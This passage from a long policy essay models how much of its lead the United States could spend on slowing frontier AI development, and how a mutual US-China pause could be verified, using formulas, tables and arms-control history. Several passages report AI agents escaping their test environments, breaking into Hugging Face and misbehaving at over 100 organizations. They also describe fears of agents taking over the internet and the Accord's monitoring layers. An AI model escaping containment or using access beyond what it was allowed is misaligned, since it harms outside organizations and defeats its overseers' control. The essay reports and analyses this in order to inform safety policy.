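With M at 12 and D at 6, this is 6 months if q is 1 and 22 months if q is 0.53. Amodei argued in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, the United States could gain that much time on its own only if Chinese research is about half as fast as American research.

Both formulas assume steady speeds. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a leader that slows down also gives up some of that speedup, and the follower may get a speedup of its own before the lead runs out.

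### When the follower copies the leader

The steady lag of the past two years is hard to square with a follower that moves at half speed and learns nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that its progress has two parts:

follower's pace = r + k × g

Here r is the follower's progress from its own research, g is the gap in months, and k is the fraction of the gap the follower closes each month by copying. Copying slows as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy. If the gap holds steady at six months while the leader runs at full speed, and r is 0.53, then k must be about 0.08. If r is only 0.1, meaning the follower depends heavily on the leader, k must be 0.15. The table shows how much of a six-month lead remains after a year.

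| Leader's pace | No copying, r = 0.53 | Copying, r = 0.53 | Copying, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 8.6 months | 4.1 months | 4.6 months |
| 0.53 | 6 months | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.25 | 2.6 months | 0.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 0 | Lost after 11 months | Lost after 8 months | 0.4 months |

A slowdown shrinks the lead more when the follower copies the leader. A pace of 0.53 no longer preserves the lead, which falls by more than half in a year. But copying can't put the follower ahead, so it overtakes only if its own research is faster than the leader's. Slowing down is therefore not very dangerous when the follower mostly copies, even though the follower is close behind.

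*America First*, an essay written soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, makes this point without the algebra. If Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the American ones might slow both countries without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and recommends measuring how much of each Chinese release comes from American models. It also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases more than their internal development. That would give copiers less to work from and preserve the lead, but it would do little about loss of control, since the companies would still be running the most capable systems internally.

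A leader that plans to slow down should therefore improve its security first. If it halved k in the r = 0.53 case, a year at that pace would leave it 3.8 months ahead instead of 2.3.

### Forethought's case for slowing down

Parrack accepts that pacing, which means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it, would be good for safety, and asks whether the United States can do it without losing its lead over China. Parrack considers capping the compute that companies use for research while letting them keep selling access to their models. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down this way and stay ahead, because its main advantage is years of compute rather than a few months of research.

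Part of the argument for slowing down is that haste also causes delays. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set at least one company back by weeks to months. A developer that lost three months a year to setbacks would make the same progress as a competitor that worked at three-quarters speed and had none. But nobody knows how many of OpenAI's setbacks a slower pace would have prevented, and a slow developer will still have some.

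If research speed grows with the square root of compute, an American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart could match the counterpart's speed using 29 percent of its own compute. It could use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack also suggests that it could instead use twice as much compute for research as China does, so that the lead grows even under a cap.

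Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong. First, China might pool its compute when the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, agrees that national totals matter less than how much compute one project can use, and judges that China has enough chips to match American training runs that use about 100,000 chips. Pooling a few startups would not achieve much, since Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But if China combines all of its compute and the leading American developer has a quarter of its country's, the American edge falls from 3.5 to 2.25, and the slowest pace that keeps the lead rises from 0.53 to 0.67. The case for pacing still holds then, with less margin, but it would fail in the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a national Chinese effort has as much compute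 as OpenAI.

Second, export controls might fail while American companies were holding back. If that halved the 3.5-to-1 edge, the slowest safe pace would be 0.76. The United States would have some protection, because it could lift a cap on research in a day, while a Chinese company would need months to buy and install the chips. But officials would have to notice that the controls were failing, and smuggled and rented chips are the hardest to count.

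The third danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident, perhaps because it misjudges an unreleased Chinese model. If China got two months ahead, an American developer that returned to full speed would gain 0.47 months every month and catch up in a little over four months. In the meantime, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI as China, which Parrack regards as protection in itself. These figures are reassuring if progress is steady, but much less so if the Chinese model is the first that can do AI research unaided, because China's pace would then no longer be 0.53 times the American pace.

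### The view in Washington

Officials tend to reject the whole calculation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes one of the assumptions behind American AI policy as the belief that China will not regulate AI, so any restriction the United States puts on itself gives ground to Beijing. The article considers this a fallacy. House Speaker Mike Johnson has publicly expressed almost the same belief, and Trump went further in October 2026 by rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

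Amodei once agreed with much of this. In the 2025 interview he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed companies down, so he wanted a bigger lead first. By November 2026 his answer had changed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his new view as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the danger of losing to China against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

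The officials' position is too strong for the measures legislators have mostly discussed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands, such as testing and security rules, would slow the US by perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race with China. A developer that moves 2 percent slower for a year falls about a week behind where it would have been.

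The officials have a much better argument against a long slowdown. If the true lead is three months and China is just as fast, slowing to half speed would use it up in six months. They also can't see inside Chinese companies, so if q were higher than they thought, they would find out only after losing ground. But the administration doesn't always act as if every restriction helps Beijing. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's as well, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

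### From the employees' letter to the Accord

The Hugging Face break-in alarmed employees at the AI companies. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The AI Daily Brief. They asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, including tools for international coordination. According to Fortune, employees would go to the government rather than their own managers because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful competitors, and nobody could verify that it had slowed. A government could hold all the companies to one rule.

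The letter asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and its signers did not all want the same thing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). But the same weekend, OpenAI announced that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

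Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
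3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay by that night, Parekh reported, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips, so a limit on research compute would reduce its sales.

On September 29 all of these companies, and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should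 receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The signers also agreed to meet regularly about standards, and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The Accord creates no legal duties and, as Gan noted, sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord's first layer would have applied directly to the Hugging Face break-in, so the Accord could prevent accidents even at full speed, but it gives none of the signers more time.

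In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. After training a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

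AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government might enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running models for users. The ban wouldn't require anyone to decide how dangerous a particular model is, but it would also stop a good deal of harmless research.

### Anthropic's delay

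Anthropic took two steps alongside the November essay. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

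Investors did not object, and Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8 percent that morning.

Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

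| Measure | Modeled by | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days, for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days, for superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Lifland | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

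The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's staff and models keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the postponed run uses them when it starts. On the model's figures, the company makes up about 94 percent of the lost time, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and weakens the loop in which each one helps to build the next, though research still continues with the previous model.

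The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on the same model and its assumptions. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the year or two that Amodei said was needed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reaches the same view with simpler reasoning. He assumes six more generations of models, and six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most. He compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon.

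But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". He and his critics may both be right. For a company two months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks is three-quarters of its lead, which is a lot to risk for a few extra days before the danger arrives.

### Whether the leader would ever slow down

There are good reasons to save a lead for later. Researchers learn more about dangerous behavior from models capable of it, and better models can help with safety research. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that a leading company acting alone accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages, so that it has more time left when its AI is just capable enough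 to take over the safety research.

But this reasoning applies equally well next month. Suppose safety work becomes 10 percent more valuable with each month of progress, and the lead has a chance h of disappearing in that month. Waiting to use the lead is worthwhile as long as 1.1 × (1 − h) is greater than 1, which means h is below about 9 percent. A company that underestimates its competitors will keep waiting until it has no lead left. It may also underestimate the danger of its own models, and it earns more money while it does.

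Amodei has partly answered this doubt by calling for a slowdown with a lead of months, even though the two-year lead he imagined in 2025 never appeared. But Anthropic has done little alone compared with what he says is necessary. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead by example on safety, and that this pushes competitors to go faster as well as to copy its good practices. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead helps a company pull others toward safer practices but "also accelerates the field", and that a company can set an example from second place too, though less powerfully. If so, the safety case for being first is weaker than the case for being near the front.

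Competition at home is probably the bigger obstacle. As in the race models, a company can slow down only as much as its lead over its nearest competitor allows, and that competitor is likely to be another American company. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that one law could bind every American company, whereas nothing comparable could bind the United States and China. Under such a law, the government would decide how to use the country's lead, but the administration in office has preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

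Lifland and colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would avoid the problem of choosing when to slow down. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. The pause would partly serve to show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research, going only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. With a six-month lead, the pause could last about six months before China caught up if Chinese research were as fast as American research had been. It could last about eleven months if Chinese research were half as fast, but only about eight if Chinese companies could also copy what the Americans had already built.

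## Agreements between unequal rivals

People who want the United States to pause first and negotiate afterward hope that China will then agree to slow down too. A larger American lead could make it either more or less likely that both governments will sign an agreement on AI and keep it. Whether the lead would get the United States better terms is a separate question, because a strong country can hold out for terms that the other side never accepts.

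### What each side would have to gain

Suppose everything the two countries can gain from AI is worth 100, and China expects to end up with e of it if they race. Racing also costs each country d, through expense, accidents and the risk of losing control. An agreement that leaves China with f is better than racing for both countries if

e − d < f < e + d

If e is 40 and d is 15, China accepts anything above 25, and the United States concedes anything below 55. If a bigger American lead lowers e to 20, the range becomes 5 to 35. The United States gets better terms, but the range is as wide as before, so a deal is no easier to find. The range widens if d is larger, meaning that both governments think racing is more dangerous.

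Most proposals for a pause, however, would freeze both countries where they are. If China's present position is worth 20 and it expects to reach 40 by racing, it will refuse to stop unless d is above 20. A country that is far behind but expects to catch up is therefore the hardest to bring into a freeze. One that expects to fall further behind should welcome a freeze, but then the leader has less reason to offer it.

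### Strength as leverage

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the prospects for productive talks with China on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It described a lead as necessary to get favorable terms from authoritarian states.

Scott Bessent made a similar claim the same day, during Trump's visit to Beijing. He said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

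Beijing may have had another reason to talk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. An American system that escaped control could damage Chinese networks, so China has a reason to negotiate even if the American lead gives Washington no leverage. The timing doesn't support Bessent's argument either. On the public test that Bloomberg Intelligence follows, the American lead shrank from 15 percent early in 2026 to 3 percent in October, while the talks progressed from a promise to meet to an agreement on a channel for incidents. But the American lead in compute remained large and may have mattered more to Beijing.

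### Pacing as containment

In September 2026, Qi, of the state newspaper Global Times, asked several Chinese commentators about the dispute between Dario Amodei, who wanted a slower pace of AI development, and Speaker Mike Johnson, who ruled out a moratorium. They saw no real dispute because they thought both men wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

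This interpretation has some basis, since a China that accepted both a slower pace and the tighter chip controls Amodei wants would stop advancing while its supply of chips got worse. But the commentators' argument is impossible to refute, because they count both racing and slowing down as containment. Some people close to the Chinese leadership do not dismiss the danger, as the November essay in the Party journal Qiushi shows. An American proposal would probably be more persuasive in Beijing if it included a visible concession by the United States, such as allowing inspections of American data centers.

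### The Baruch Plan and SALT I

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. On June 14 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous kind of atomic work, from uranium mines to large reactors. It would send inspectors into every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

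Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. In late December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor that week. Stalin expected to have a bomb within a few years, and under the plan his scientists would have had to stop while the Americans still had their bombs.

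The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, ended in May 1972 with one agreement that limited missile defenses and another that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers for intercontinental missiles, including those under construction, compared with 1,054 for the United States. But the United States had more bombers and about twice as many warheads.

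These two cases support the view that the side behind will not agree to stay there, but much else had changed between them. The Baruch Plan would have put a whole industry under foreign ownership and sent inspectors across a closed country, where they might also have found targets for American bombers. SALT I left factories alone, and each side could count the other's launchers with its own satellites. By 1972 both governments had been through the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had also fought border clashes with China and had reason to want better relations with Washington.

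Two cases from the years in between make the comparison more useful, because the balance of power hardly changed from one to the next.

| Year | Proposal | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | International ownership of atomic industry | American monopoly | No agreement |
| 1963 | Hotline, and a ban on nuclear tests above ground | Large American lead in missiles | Agreement |
| 1964 | Verified freeze on missiles and bombers | Large American lead in missiles | Soviet refusal |
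| 1972 | Limits on missile launchers and defenses | Rough parity | Agreement |

In 1963 the Soviet Union, although well behind the United States, accepted a hotline and a test ban that let it keep testing underground and building missiles. In 1964 it refused President Johnson's proposed freeze, which would have kept it behind. A large lead seems to hinder agreements that would lock it in, but not agreements that reduce accidents or shared harm. Four cases cannot prove this, and the 1964 proposal also involved inspections that Moscow disliked for other reasons.

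China has behaved the same way over its own nuclear weapons. When the Trump administration pressed it to join US–Russian arms talks in 2020, the Chinese official Fu Cong replied that China would be happy to take part if the United States reduced its arsenal, then more than ten times as large as China's, to China's level.

In one important exception from before the nuclear age, strength did bring better terms. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleships to 60 percent of the American or British total, because the United States could easily have outbuilt it and because the Americans agreed not to fortify their western Pacific islands further. But Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

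### Why an agreement to pause has a clock

Besides signing an agreement, each government has to believe it could respond in time if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and includes both copying and the follower's own research.

A leader that pauses alone is exposed, although less than its lead suggests. Let u be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If the follower was keeping pace beforehand and its own research continues at a steady speed, then

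time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If copying contributes four times as much as research, the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. Slowing down without stopping can even increase the overall risk. In Gan's scenario, a rule that caps the monthly risk from the leader's own systems lowers the chance that those systems cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

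A mutual pause can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. Gan estimates that a 12-month pause with continued safety research leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do, so an agreement adds very little at that length. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, whereas a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent. These estimates apply only if whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the chance after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent.

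Both countries keep installing chips during a pause, so a follower that later breaks the agreement can catch up faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts a secret program in month 24 has the same distance to cover as in month 0 but four times the research capacity, so it needs 5.7 months instead of 12 to catch up with the halted leader. The leader therefore has less than half as long to discover the program and react, even though the gap in ability looks unchanged from outside.

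### What monitoring must achieve

In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A cheater that the other side catches in time ends up in an open race. If inspectors would detect a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, and w is the number of months in which a discovery still helps, the chance of missing the program is e^(−m × w). (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) Cheating does not pay if

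1 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) + 3.2 × e^(−m × w) ≤ 2.5

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. With 12 months to respond, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, because a cheater that gets caught loses so much.

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. In the example, this limits m to 0.056, so the shortest workable response time is 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

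| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed (m) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, it would last 25.5 months. But if the leader needed two months to restart its own program after catching a cheater, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

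Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Deterrence is also a low standard, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. Catching nine cheaters in ten would require about six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example.

The threat to resume racing must also be believable, and the same danger that gives countries a reason to pause can make the pause harder to enforce. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with the scenario's own, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat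 to work, but by then time is limited, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### When the rivals are more alike

Gan's results also bear directly on the effect of imbalance. Each row of the following table changes the original example in one respect.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from copying, not 81% | 2.5 |
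| Follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader expects 55% of the control that a race would decide, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% | 2.9 |

In the middle rows, inequality makes an agreement easier to enforce. A follower with plenty of chips and good research of its own catches up quickly, in 4.4 months if its compute equals the leader's, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal rivals have no gap to close, so a cheater is ahead from the first day.

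The last two rows point the other way. A follower that expects to lose a race is more tempted to cheat, because an agreement would preserve only its small share while successful cheating would still bring it everything. A larger American lead in technology gives the United States more time to respond, but it probably also makes Beijing expect a smaller share. Gan varies these opposing effects separately, so the model does not determine which is stronger.

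### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause, called Plan A. As Gan summarizes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035 they pause frontier development at the level of top human experts, then restart it in 2040. Both governments disclose how much compute they have, and inspectors check the figures by counting chips and visiting data centers. Developers may train models only at sites that have passed an audit, and they must do their research openly.

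These measures address the right problem, because a secret program needs chips that inspectors have not counted. But the pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, each country would end the pause with about 1,000 times the compute and 32 times the research capacity it had at the start. Plan A's pause would also begin with better AI, which Gan assumes does research ten times as fast with the same compute, so a cheater might need only weeks.

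In Gan's model, the time to catch up shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement could keep it from shrinking by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. But a limit on chips would hurt chipmakers and lock in the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, the kind of freeze that Moscow rejected in 1964. As milder remedies, Gan suggests an earlier restart date and a standard of detection that becomes stricter as the pause goes on.

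Plan A would also need something closer to the inspectors proposed in the Baruch Plan than to the satellites used to verify SALT, because satellites cannot see what chips a building contains. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, but a government that opens its data centers also shows a rival where to aim cyberattacks or missiles. This risk may matter more to the weaker country.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

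The actual agreements are much more modest. At their meeting in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the last such dialogue took place in May 2024.

At the White House summit in September, the two governments set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and scheduled the next exchange for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. They did not even keep to the shared term "super intelligence", since the Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "China-U.S.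 AI Dialogue".

Xiao explains in *Beyond the AI Race* that a channel could matter because a country damaged by a malfunctioning AI system may mistake the failure for an attack, and the speed of such systems leaves little time to check. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have wanted an explanation within hours. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

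A channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled partly on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. Those talks began in 1998, but China suspended them from 2022 to 2024 after a senior American politician visited Taiwan.

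Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations. The difference determines whether a drone may choose its own target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

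The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), is vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement is broader, but neither includes a way to check compliance.

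None of these measures limits the pace of development, so none would keep China behind. They resemble the 1963 hotline more than SALT I, and fit the pattern in which unequal rivals can agree to prevent accidents. They also fit Xiao's view that distrust rules out grand bargains for now, but that small practical steps might reduce it.

### Seeking cooperation while tightening chip controls

The American rule on rented compute took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he also praised the chip restrictions and called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the agreement and the restrictions, because keeping a human in charge of military operations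 has "nothing to do with competition".

He may be right about limited measures, since China agreed to them in a week when it had good reason to be angry. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends making the separation deliberate. Technical experts would exchange information about AI risks without trading concessions, and any talks about export controls would take place elsewhere. This would protect the exchange from the trade dispute, but neither side could offer the other much.

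In Gan's model, controls make an agreement easier to enforce. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader increases that time to 14.9 months, so protecting models helps more than restricting chips.

But a verified pause would require China to declare its chips, and some of them were smuggled in. A complete list would help American prosecutors find the smugglers, so Beijing would probably leave those chips out unless Washington offered an amnesty. That omission would give inspectors too low a total from the start.

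Controls may also lead the two governments to different forecasts. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, while Beijing has restricted imports of American chips as if it expects its own industry to catch up. Suppose Washington thinks China would end up with 20 of the 100 points by racing, Beijing thinks 45, and each expects racing to use up 10 of its own points. Beijing then wants at least 35 and Washington offers at most 30, so they cannot agree. If they shared either forecast, they could reach a deal that left both better off than racing.

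Offering China more chips could make up the difference, but it would also let China catch up sooner if it cheated. Renting out the chips would be safer than selling them, because the United States could cut off access as soon as it discovered a secret program. The November rule restricts such rentals, and China may not want to depend on chips that the United States can switch off.
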